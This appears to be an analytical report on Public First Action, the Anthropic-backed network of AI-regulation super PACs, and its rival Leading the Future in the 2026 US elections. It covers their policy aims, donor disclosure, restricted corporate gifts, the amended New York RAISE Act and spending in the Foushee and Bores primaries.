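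The Texas Tribune (2026) cited Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values as examples of "generic-sounding names" that hide a connection to the AI industry, and grouped them with committees funded by "pro-AI tech executives". This is awkward for the network, whose main policy demand is that AI companies be more open with the public.

### The policy agenda

Public First Action's website gives "Accountability and Transparency" as its top issue, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. The fullest list of its priorities appears in a February 2026 announcement by its main donor. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the group would work with politicians of any party who shared four aims:

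- rules that show the public how frontier AI companies manage the risks of their models;
- a strong federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards;
- export controls on AI chips, to keep the United States ahead of authoritarian rivals;
- targeted regulation of the nearest severe risks, which it named as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The announcement mentions child protection but does not list it as one of the four. The network gives it much more prominence when addressing voters and candidates. In a June 2026 statement, Stewart listed children first, followed by American workers and competition with China, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). He did not mention biological weapons. The network can pursue all of these aims, but as with the alliance against the moratorium,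 its public messages focus on different risks from those that most worry many of its backers.

The group's position on preemption depends on what Congress offers in return. Carson's condition, in his remarks to CNBC, was a "comprehensive federal approach". The group's first advertisement supported Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the moratorium, and praised two of her bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. The second bill seeks to write into law the national framework that Trump had called for in his order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*. The group's praise for that bill suggests that it does not oppose preemption on principle.

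Leading the Future's stated position is fairly close to Public First's. Josh Vlasto told CNBC that the network was not against state laws and that it supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act. By then, Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the act's reporting requirements and penalties. Both networks also favour protecting children online. They differ on how much a federal law would have to require before it could replace the state laws, and the word "comprehensive" leaves Carson plenty of room to accept or reject a particular bill.

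Anthropic has since raised its demands. When it gave another $20 million in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient". It now wants developers to test dangerous models and submit them to independent evaluation, and governments to be able to slow or block a release. The February list included none of these powers. If Public First insists on them in a federal law, a deal with the industry's side becomes harder to reach.

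### Choosing whom to support

In February 2026, Public First Action sent a questionnaire to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. It covered transparency, child safety, effects on workers, national security, whistleblower protection and how federal and state governments should divide responsibility for AI. The group told Axios that it wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic. Leading the Future also uses a questionnaire, along with candidates' public statements and records.

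Most candidates have no voting record on AI, so asking for their views is a sensible start. But a candidate can easily give the answer a group wants, especially when it may bring millions of dollars in support. Whether the candidate meant it becomes clear only when a bill comes up that the party's leaders or donors dislike.

The network initially planned to support 30 to 50 candidates from both parties, according to CNBC's *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations*. By July, Carson was aiming for 50 to 60 races. The network had backed candidates in 11 races by then, and all except Bores had won.

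That record mostly reflects the candidates it picked. The two veterans in Texas, Alex Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz, were heavy favourites, according to NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska were incumbents. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Fortune (2026) that AI groups usually support incumbents, who usually win. Backing favourites also raised the success rate of the crypto industry's Fairshake. In the 2026 elections it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

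A group may still have reasons to spend on a likely winner. A legislator in a safe seat may stay in Congress for decades and will probably remember who helped. A long list of victories also impresses other candidates who don't check how close the races were. But a group that wants to change what Congress does benefits only if the legislator does something he or she would not have done otherwise.

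Before the general election, Citation Needed's *Public First* showed $23.3 million in super PAC spending on 14 races. That figure excludes the nonprofit's issue advertising, so it can't be compared directly with Carson's target. More than half, $13.2 million, supported Bores. Of the remaining $10 million or so, over $7 million went into Republican contests. None of the $23.3 million paid for attacks on a Democrat. The network's spending therefore looks mostly Democratic overall, but mostly Republican if Bores's race is excluded.

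Some people on the pro-regulation side dislike these choices. A commenter on Transformer's article accused the group of funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against moderate Republicans, and of alienating the left by entering contentious Democratic primaries. One of its choices does suggest a loose standard for picking candidates. Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reported that Public First Action's advertisements featured four Republicans who had backed guardrails. One was Representative Byron Donalds of Florida, but Leading the Future was also supporting his campaign for governor with $5 million. Both networks may have had good reasons to support Donalds, but they cannot both have been right about how he would act on AI regulation, which divides them.

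### Advertisements about other subjects

The first advertisements for Blackburn and Ricketts were about technology policy. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* reports that Blackburn's focused on children's online safety and Ricketts's on keeping AI chips away from China. In contested House primaries, the network's super PACs avoided the subject. The Foushee advertisement presented her as a progressive who would stand up to Trump and immigration raids, even though a proposed data centre was a major issue in her district. NBC News found no mention of AI in the Texas advertisements either.

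In June, ArcaMax reported that both networks had largely kept AI out of their advertising. Carson told NBC News that "AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind" and that people worry about the cost of living, corruption and whether the economy works for them. He also called those concerns "inseparable from AI", which is a better reason to mention AI in the ads than to omit it.

The advertisements may have differed because they had different audiences. According to Urwin, Public First Action described the Blackburn campaign as a way of "thanking" her, and such a message is partly meant to show the senator and her colleagues that work on AI policy earns public praise. The advertisements in the House primary had to win votes, and the consultants evidently thought that voters cared more about ICE.

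Fairshake used this method too, but a pro-regulation group has more to lose from it. The crypto industry was content for voters never to think about crypto, whereas Public First says it wants AI to become a normal campaign topic and that voters are on its side. Campaigning on immigration in a primary may help elect a friendly legislator, but it doesn't show the winner whether voters will reward support for AI rules. Not mentioning AI also makes the group easier to attack. Foushee's challenger, Nida Allam, told voters that an AI-linked group was spending on the incumbent's behalf, and the group had told them nothing about AI that might have put the accusation in context.

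### Can a smaller fund cancel a larger one?

Shortly after the launch, Daniel Eth, who blogs as danieleth, argued that Public First could hold off Leading the Future with a fraction of that group's money. He had earlier expected the AI industry to become about as dominant in politics as crypto. Now that there was a second fund, he thought the two efforts together might even leave supporters of regulation stronger.

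His argument begins with diminishing returns. Each side will spend first on the candidates and races that matter most to it, so each further dollar will do less. If, for illustration, the effect of spending grew with its square root, a $50 million fund would have about 70% of the effect of a $100 million fund. The smaller fund would still need some other advantage to close the remaining gap.

Eth argues that politicians face a difficult choice when large donors are on one side and voters are on the other, but that with large donors on both sides, they can follow public opinion and still have money for a campaign. The smaller fund only has to be big enough for a candidate who supports regulation to survive an attack, even if it doesn't match the larger one. Eth adds that most politicians probably share the public's unease about AI, and that many are tired of technology companies that resist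 all accountability.

He also expected the industry's money to become a liability, and noted that Bores was already campaigning on Leading the Future's opposition to him. He thought the industry's network would spread its efforts over more issues, such as energy supply and local resistance to data centres, while Public First stayed with a few. Finally, he argued that $50 million from the other side would surprise politicians more than the industry's $100 million, because they had always known that rich technology companies might spend against them.

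The argument has never been properly tested, because Public First did not stay small. By the end of June 2026 it had announced $80 million, slightly more than the lowest count of what Leading the Future had raised. In the Manhattan primary, where the two networks opposed each other directly, Public First spent $13.2 million for Bores and Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Bores lost. This is only weak evidence against Eth's argument, since Bores's main rival was the favourite and was backed by a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

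The Manhattan race shows more about what it costs to defend a candidate. When the group announced its $80 million, Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", according to Axios. Five defences as expensive as the one for Bores would have cost $66 million. Anthropic's restricted gift accounted for $20 million of the group's money, leaving about $60 million for everything else. Leading the Future could have attacked the same five people for $40 million, and it would have chosen where and when. Public First could not have kept Carson's promise to many people at once, so its value depends on the industry attacking only a few at a time, or on candidates surviving with much less help than Bores received.

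Public opinion protects a politician only if people vote on it. In July, Axios judged in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Eth had predicted that two rival funds would make AI a more prominent issue. The funds attracted extensive press coverage, but few voters can have learned about AI policy from ads that didn't mention it.

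AI did become prominent by the autumn, largely for other reasons. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran paid messages about holding technology companies to account. It had found only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, so its claim that the message wins elections needs stronger evidence than this count, which shows only that many campaigns thought the message worth paying for. The most common themes were data centres, the cost of living and corruption, rather than frontier AI safety. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) also named voters' anger over data centres as a factor in Democratic victories.

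Eth's prediction about toxic money holds up better. Tech Oversight recorded an advertisement attacking Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, for receiving support from an AI super PAC. The same attack also works against Public First, as Allam had shown a few months earlier in a neighbouring part of the state. The Nation (2026) listed Public First's committees alongside those of OpenAI's leaders and Meta as corporate attempts to influence elections. Some voters evidently saw both funds as groups of AI companies, whereas Eth had assumed they would see one as for the public and the other as against it.

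It is harder to tell whether legislators now feel safer supporting regulation, because those Public First reassured would act the same way as those who were never afraid. Carson told CNBC in July that he was seeing more AI bills and more discussion of them in Congress, but by then new models such as Anthropic's Mythos had given legislators a separate reason to worry about AI.

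## Who pays for Public First, and what stays undisclosed

Most of what is known about Public First's income comes from its own announcements. The founders set out in November 2025 to raise about $50 million. By the following spring, the goal for the midterms had risen to $75 million, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Public First Action*. Carson told Axios in April 2026 that the nonprofit had more than $50 million, and at the end of June the group announced that it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic added $20 million three weeks later, bringing the total to at least $100 million.

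The group said that $20 million of the $80 million had arrived in the previous ten days. Its total therefore rose from about $60 million on 20 June to $100 million on 21 July. Alex Bores lost his primary on 23 June, and the organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending on such races. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had not given again by then, so the June money came from other donors. Hardly any of their names are public. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), the bipartisan super PAC's filing with the FEC, itemizes only one donation from those ten days, for $5,000.

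Outsiders cannot yet check the $80 million. A nonprofit reports its total income to the Internal Revenue Service once a year, as NOTUS explains, and the FEC's reports cover only the super PACs. At the end of June, the network's three super PACs held about $2.1 million combined, while Leading the Future held $31.5 million. Based on such filings, Axios wrote in July that the pro-regulation groups were "far behind industry fundraising", two weeks after it had reported the $80 million. The network keeps most of its money in the nonprofit and moves it to the super PACs as they need it, so Public First can announce a total without its opponents being able to look up how much is left. Fairshake, by contrast, made a point of advertising its reserves.

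### Anthropic's two gifts and their terms

Anthropic gave its first $20 million on 12 February 2026. It announced its second $20 million in a statement dated 21 July, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported it the next day. This brought the company's total to $40 million more than three months before the election.

The February statement did not mention any restriction on the money, and the headline on Birnbaum's report that day said Anthropic was pledging it "to candidates". In April, Transformer reported that the company had earmarked the gift so that the group could not use it to "influence federal elections". The July statement went further, saying that neither donation could be used to elect or defeat federal, state or local candidates. That would also rule out races for governor, in which both AI networks took an interest. The terms may always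 have been that broad, with the earlier report giving only part of them, or Anthropic may have tightened them later.

Neither statement gives a reason for the restriction. It may have been a legal precaution, since federal law bars government contractors from spending on federal elections and Anthropic has had federal contracts. But that would not explain why the company included state and local races.

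The restriction stops the nonprofit from passing Anthropic's money to a super PAC or using it for an advertisement that asks people to vote for someone. On the day of the first gift, Public First Action launched its Tennessee advertisement supporting two of Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills while she was running for governor. NOTUS notes that nonprofits may name candidates and comment on their AI records without disclosing donors, provided they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". It is not public whether Anthropic's money paid for the Blackburn advertisement. The published terms would probably have allowed it, although praising a candidate's bills in her own state can help her campaign.

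Money is also interchangeable, so a gift restricted to education can still increase a nonprofit's election spending. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can use that gift for all its education work and move the $15 million it had set aside for education to elections. It would then spend $30 million on elections, double what it had planned, and $20 million on education, an increase of only $5 million. None of the company's money would go to elections.

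The restriction would limit election spending only if the nonprofit wanted to spend more on elections than all its other donors had given. Public First has not come close to that. By 30 September 2026, the nonprofit had sent about $24 million to the super PACs, and donors other than Anthropic had given at least twice as much. The restriction does guarantee that $40 million goes to non-election work, some of which the group would have done anyway.

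Tax law lets a 501(c)(4) take part in elections only if that is not its main activity, which lawyers commonly read as less than half of its spending. Restricted gifts that pay for education therefore also raise the amount the group may spend on elections.

The timing of the nonprofit's payments is consistent with Anthropic's gift having freed up other money, but doesn't prove it. Citation Needed lists only one payment from the nonprofit to the super PACs before the gift, $50,000 in December. Between 17 and 24 February, within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement, the nonprofit sent them $5.5 million. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported on 19 February that the network's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Bores. However, Texas and North Carolina held their primaries on 3 March, so the super PACs would have needed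 money in February even without the gift.

### Following $1 million to an advertisement

On 24 February, Public First Action gave exactly $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC. Nobody outside the group knows where that money came from. Suppose one person supplied all of it and it was spent on advertisements for a Democrat. The public could see the following.

1. The donor gives $1 million to Public First Action. The public sees nothing at the time. The nonprofit's annual tax return later includes the sum in its total income, without a public record of the donor's name.
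2. Public First Action gives $1 million to Public First PAC. The super PAC's next quarterly report shows the date, the amount and the nonprofit's name.
3. Public First PAC passes the money to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Both committees report the transfer, but the money has been in an account with other people's donations, so it no longer belongs to any one donor.
4. Jobs and Democracy PAC buys an advertisement. It has to notify the FEC within 24 or 48 hours, and the advertisement has to name the committee.

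The last step, the PAC's spending, is the most open. On 24 April, Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported two payments to the firm Bryson Gillette for Brian Poindexter's race in Ohio's 7th district. Two days earlier, it had paid $18,000 to produce an advertisement and $57,720 to run it online. Anyone in the district could find out what the advertisement cost, who made it and which committee paid, and could then trace the committee's money back to Public First Action, but no further.

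Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million directly to Public First PAC on 4 May, and the committee's report lists his name, employer and occupation. But the disclosure rules allowed the committee to wait until 15 July to file that report, too late to inform voters in the Manhattan primary three weeks earlier, on which the network had spent more than on any other race.

### The unnamed donors

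In April, Transformer used the restriction on Anthropic's gift to estimate how much election money came from undisclosed donors. The nonprofit had sent at least $5.5 million to super PACs, which exist to influence elections. Anthropic was its only known donor, and the nonprofit could not use Anthropic's money for that purpose. Transformer concluded that at least $5.5 million must have come from other, unnamed donors.

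Citation Needed lists the nonprofit's payments by date, so readers can check the total. In February the nonprofit made two payments of $1.5 million each and others of $1 million, $650,000, $500,000 and $350,000, which add up to $5.5 million. The December payment brings the total to $5.55 million.

The inference depends on Public First Action keeping Anthropic's money separate in its accounts, and there is no sign that it doesn't. It also applies only to the company. Anthropic's founders, employees and investors could all give to the nonprofit anonymously and would be counted as donors other than Anthropic. The calculation doesn't show whether the money came from one person or several hundred.

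The same calculation now gives a much larger figure. According to Transformer's tracker, by 30 September the nonprofit had given about $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $1 million to Public First PAC. It had also given $7.9 million to the Republican committee, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), for a total of about $24.3 million. The three super PACs had raised about $29.7 million, excluding transfers between them, so roughly 82% of their money came through the nonprofit from unnamed donors.

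That figure is likely to rise, because on 2 December the tracker showed donations only to 30 September, and the committees' post-election reports were due the next day. The tracker's list of Jobs and Democracy's main donors also omits the source of a little over $1 million of the group's income.

A larger sum, about $36 million, never entered the super PACs. This is what remains of a $100 million total after subtracting Anthropic's $40 million and the $24.3 million, and it would be somewhat less if the group counted direct gifts to the super PACs in its announcements. Some of it probably paid for staff and issue advertising, and the group may have kept some for later elections. Its tax return should eventually give a rough idea of how it used the money.

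People have speculated about who the donors are. Gizmodo, drawing on the *New York Times*, listed three wealthy people who seemed to be involved at the start: Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Taking part in early discussions does not mean any of them gave money, and a representative told Gizmodo that Moskovitz and his philanthropic organizations were not funding the effort.

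### The named donors

People who gave directly to the super PACs had to disclose their names and employers. Together they gave about $4.3 million by 30 September. These are the largest individual donors, with their gifts to all three committees added together.

| Donor | Employer | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $1,004,900 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $600,000 |
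| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Todor Markov | Meta Superintelligence Labs | $100,000 |
| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | $75,000 |

Anthropic's people gave about $3.4 million, or 78% of the total. Leike leads the company's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Cohen is an AI policy researcher at Berkeley. Among the smaller donors, Dillon Bowen of OpenAI and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic gave $5,000 each. (Technology workers have also given to Guardrails Alliance, a separate group.)

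Links to effective altruism are harder to document because donors have to disclose their employer but not their philosophical views. Transformer said the donors disclosed by April included people linked to effective altruism and the AI safety community in the San Francisco Bay Area. But Cohen, the largest disclosed donor at the time, told Transformer that "The OpenAI/a16z PAC motivated me in particular."

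The restriction on Anthropic's corporate gifts does not apply to its employees. Between 8 and 11 June, four of them and Woolverton gave Public First PAC a total of $2.4 million. On 12 June, eleven days before the Manhattan primary, the committee sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was supporting Bores. Anthropic's own $40 million stayed out of elections, but its employees helped pay for advertisements supporting Bores.

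### A transparency group with anonymous donors

Transformer called it ironic that a group whose top policy issue is accountability and transparency was "operating as a 'dark money' vehicle". The criticism carries some weight because Transformer had little reason to embarrass Public First. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for AI safety research.

Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on its donors. Cohen defended the arrangement, saying that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is standard in Washington generally, but in April Transformer found that Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit sending money to super PACs. Transformer expected others to follow.

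A better defence, which Transformer acknowledged, is that the two kinds of secrecy carry different risks. Disclosure rules for AI companies are meant to help the public judge whether a product could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, while those for donors are meant to prevent corruption and show voters who is trying to persuade them. A group can reasonably care more about the first problem. But both sets of rules rest on the principle that outsiders should be able to check what powerful organizations tell them, and Public First is asking voters to trust it about its own money.

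Public First could legally publish its donors' names. If it did, some donors would probably give less or nothing, and its opponents would probably still keep Build American AI's donors anonymous. Some donors may worry about their careers, especially if they work for a company whose leaders fund the other side. But employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have given to the super PACs under their own names.

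Leading the Future discloses more about its election money. It had raised $75.5 million by 31 March 2026, according to Transformer, nearly all of it from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. A voter who sees an ad from one of its super PACs can therefore find out within minutes which investors and executives paid for it.

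Donors' names do not reveal everything. The Brockmans gave in a "personal capacity", and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms even though its president is one of the biggest donors. Perplexity is a government contractor and may not spend on federal elections, so its $100,000 came from a technically separate company called Perplex AI.

Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, is at least as secretive about its donors as Public First Action. Citation Needed lists its funding as undisclosed. Leading the Future has given it money, and according to Transformer, it "almost certainly" had other donors. It runs campaigns against stricter AI regulation and presents them as having broad public support, but people who see its issue ads can't find out who else paid for them.

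Leading the Future discloses much more than Public First about who pays for its election advertisements, because its donors give to a super PAC, which reports their names and then passes some of the money to a nonprofit. Most of Public First's donors give to a nonprofit that keeps their names private and then passes some of the money to super PACs. Slightly more is known about who pays for Public First's issue advertising than for Leading the Future's, because Public First's largest known donor announced both its gifts and eventually published the terms.

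### Is Anthropic buying rules that suit it?

Molly White's site Citation Needed reports that critics suspect Anthropic of "pushing policies that would benefit its business". In *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR report published by WYSU, White said the conflict between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The two companies compete for customers, staff and investment, and both were planning to sell shares to the public for the first time. NPR disclosed that Anthropic is one of its financial supporters.

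Anthropic's gifts were large compared with its other political spending. The company spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures NPR cites from Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics. That was more than four times as much as a year earlier. Its donation to Public First Action in the same quarter was about thirteen times as large as its lobbying spending.

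Regulation could help Anthropic in several ways. Compliance would burden small companies most, as Leading the Future's backers argue, because testing and audits cost about the same whatever a developer's size. Anthropic already does some of this work, so a law requiring it of everyone would add more to its rivals' costs than to Anthropic's. Stricter chip controls would hold back Chinese competitors.

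In February Anthropic denied that the policies were for its own benefit and wrote that effective governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also said that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. A law that exempted everyone else would not hurt a start-up with a modest model, which answers the most common version of the charge. But the exemption would not help a start-up about to catch up with the leaders, or address any advantage Anthropic might gain over OpenAI, Google and Meta.

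The demands in Anthropic's July statement make the question harder. Few companies interested only in profit would ask that governments be able to fine them and block their models, because a regulator could then delay a release worth billions of dollars. But Anthropic had already limited its Mythos Preview model to selected cyber defenders, because the model could find serious flaws in widely used software. A company that holds back a product loses sales to competitors that don't. If a law required all of them to be equally careful, Anthropic would no longer be at a disadvantage, and the public would also be safer.

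In the statement, Anthropic also asks the government to curb "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. This request protects the company more directly. Anthropic presents it as a national security measure because authoritarian countries could use the method to catch up, but the curbs would also stop competitors from copying a product that is expensive to develop.

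Self-interest alone does not make a proposal bad, and a company that believes its product is dangerous would probably ask for many of the same rules as one that wants to burden its rivals. The details of a bill would be better evidence of motive than what the company says. A bill written mainly for Anthropic's benefit would only make the company's existing practices the legal standard, while one written for safety would also require things Anthropic does not yet do. The company would also have to keep supporting the bill when those requirements became expensive.

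Gifts from employees of rival companies are some evidence that support for Public First extends beyond Anthropic's commercial interests, but they make up only about 8% of the money from named individuals. The donors of the other $60 million matter more. If many of them own shares in Anthropic, the network depends on the company's success far more than the official $40 million suggests. White's description of a fight between two companies is much less convincing if these donors are mostly philanthropists with no stake in Anthropic.

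## Two Democratic primaries: North Carolina's 4th district and New York's 12th

Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's committee for Democratic contests, put most of the money it spent before the general election into two House primaries in safe Democratic seats. In March 2026, it helped Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina defeat a challenger from the left by less than one percentage point. Three months later, in Manhattan, it backed Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future was trying to defeat, and he lost by four points.

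### Foushee against Allam

Foushee was seeking a third term in a district that includes the university cities of Durham and Chapel Hill. Her challenger, the Durham County commissioner Nida Allam, had worked on Bernie Sanders's presidential campaigns and had lost to Foushee in 2022.

The two candidates' differences on AI were mostly about data centres. A developer had proposed one in Apex, a town in the district. Allam campaigned against it and supported Sanders's call for a national moratorium on building data centres, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. Foushee did not support the Apex project either, but she thought local leaders should decide. She also wanted Congress to set federal standards for data centres' effects on the local environment and infrastructure, according to NBC News' *Rep. Valerie Foushee defeats progressive challenger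 Nida Allam in North Carolina primary*.

Foushee also appealed to a group interested in legislation because she co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, which will help shape the party's position on preemption. The Intercept's *Nida Allam Concedes to Valerie Foushee With Razor-Thin Loss for Progressives* (2026) reports that critics consider the commission too close to the industry.

Jobs and Democracy spent about $1.6 million on Foushee, much of it in the last weeks of the campaign. Foushee's campaign had reported raising only about $550,000 by 11 February. Allam made the spending her closing argument. At a late-February event against the Apex project, she said the AI companies were "so concerned with cleaning up their image" that they had entered the race. Her last advertisement linked the money to the American and Israeli attack on Iran that weekend, in which the US military had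 reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude. After losing, she said that "the AI lobby just bought their first seat in Congress" (WUNC, *Allam concedes to Foushee in Congressional primary, won't seek recount*, 2026). Foushee thanked voters for rejecting "baseless attacks from out-of-state groups" and listed regulating AI among her priorities.

Reporters disagreed about what kind of group had helped her. The Intercept wrote of "Pro-AI groups", while Fox News' *Nida Allam launches Democratic primary challenge against Rep. Valerie Foushee* described Jobs and Democracy as a super PAC "pushing for AI regulation". Both descriptions have some basis, since the network's largest known donor sells AI and the network supports stricter rules.

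Carolina Journal reported an unofficial result of 49.18% to 48.22%, a gap of about 1,200 votes out of roughly 125,000. Advertising that moved 600 voters, or about one in 200, from Allam to Foushee would have changed the winner, so $1.6 million could easily have been decisive.

But four progressive groups spent nearly $2 million to support Allam. About half of that came from American Priorities, a super PAC set up to counter the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, which had spent heavily for Foushee in 2022. Foushee also had $600,000 in support from a committee unconnected with AI. Outside spending was therefore close to even, at about $2.2 million for Foushee and $2 million for Allam. Without Jobs and Democracy's spending, Allam's outside supporters would have outspent Foushee's by more than three to one. The AI-linked money probably did save Foushee's seat, but by offsetting what other groups spent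 for Allam.

Allam's complaint about the choice of candidate is harder to answer. She wants to stop all data centre construction and would be unlikely to vote for the industry's version of preemption, so the two women would probably have voted the same way on the issue that matters most to Public First. The network spent $1.6 million to keep a friendly legislator in an influential position, and it turned Sanders's supporters against itself, although the left had been part of the alliance that defeated the moratorium on state laws. Chris Cooper, a political scientist in North Carolina, told NOTUS that AI money was unlikely to become as toxic among Democrats as AIPAC's, so the network may have expected the resentment to pass.

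### What the RAISE Act requires

In New York, the network was defending Bores, a state assemblyman who had already helped pass an AI law. He sponsored the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, and the legislature approved it in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). She signed on the condition that legislators agree to replace much of the text in the new year. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

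Under the final version, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

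Each time the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report a serious incident to the regulator within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions in detail. These are the main differences.

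| | Original act | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those spending over $5 million on computing for one frontier model and over $100 million in total | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Unsafe models | No release if it would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban on release |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection from retaliation | Section removed |
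| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Regulator | Homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to write further rules |

The most important loss was the ban on unsafe releases. Without it, the act mostly requires companies to disclose information. The change in coverage also matters, because an AI company can raise billions from investors and train a very powerful model before it has much revenue. The sponsors had wanted to cover such companies, as well as Chinese developers with relatively low revenues.

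The amended law might have been weaker still. Hochul opened negotiations by proposing an almost word-for-word copy of California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report most safety incidents, starting only when they know one has happened. New York legislators restored the 72-hour deadline and extended it to incidents a company reasonably believes have occurred. They also won the new office, whose power to write rules has no equivalent in California. Bores said the result "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

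Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores in November 2025, before Hochul signed anything, and spent nearly all the money after legislators had agreed to remove the ban on unsafe releases. By July 2026, its spokesman said the group supported the final act. Although its advertising could no longer change that law, it could still affect what other legislators expected to happen if they sponsored one.

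### The money for and against Bores

New York's 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan and has the highest income per person of any congressional district. Its longtime congressman, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. Bores entered the race in October 2025. Weigel observed at the time that Bores was far from the lead when the industry singled him out. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future portrayed him as a tool of effective altruism. Bores answered that the group seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman".

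An early advertisement from the group warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU (2026). Another attacked Bores's earlier work in technology. Bores used to work at the data company Palantir and says he left because of its work on immigration enforcement. He sent the group a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of making false statements, but the group refused to back down, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). Among Manhattan Democrats, a link to immigration raids was probably more damaging than a link to AI regulation. Fairshake had chosen its attacks in the same way.

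Three super PACs, the largest of which was Jobs and Democracy, paid for most of the support for Bores. Transformer reported that DREAM NYC, which supported only Bores, had raised $402,510 by the end of March, including $290,000 from Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic and $100,000 from an employee of the trading firm Jane Street. DREAM NYC reported to the FEC that it had spent $1.67 million on Bores by 10 June, so most of its money must have come in after March.

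The third, You Can Push Back, had raised $3.5 million by the end of May, and its FEC report shows that all but $1,500 came from Chris Larsen. Larsen is an investor in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and a co-founder of Ripple, which had helped to finance Fairshake. His money for You Can Push Back was meant to protect a politician from a campaign modeled on Fairshake's.

| Spender | Main source of money | Goal | Amount |
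|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Defeat Bores | $8.2 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First Action and Public First PAC | Elect Bores | $13.2 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | Elect Bores | $1.9 million by 31 May, plus $1 million in running costs |
| DREAM NYC | Daniel Ziegler and others | Elect Bores | $1.67 million by 10 June |
| Guardrails Alliance | Unions and technology workers | Elect Bores | $250,000 pledged |
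| Michael Bloomberg | His own fortune | Elect Micah Lasher | $10 million |

The figures for the smaller committees don't cover the last stretch of the campaign. On primary day, Nguyen (2026), in *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*, put the total for Bores at $19.4 million. A few days later, Politico counted just over $18 million, including roughly $12 million from Public First.

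Public First was slow to commit large sums. Bloomberg Government reported that Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million attacking Bores when Jobs and Democracy spent its first $450,000 in February. The committee's total had hardly changed by the end of March. By 9 June, two weeks before the primary, it had reached $3.9 million, according to the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). About 70% of the committee's spending on Bores came in the last two weeks. If early money is worth more in a primary, as danieleth argues, Public First bought most of its advertising when it was least useful.

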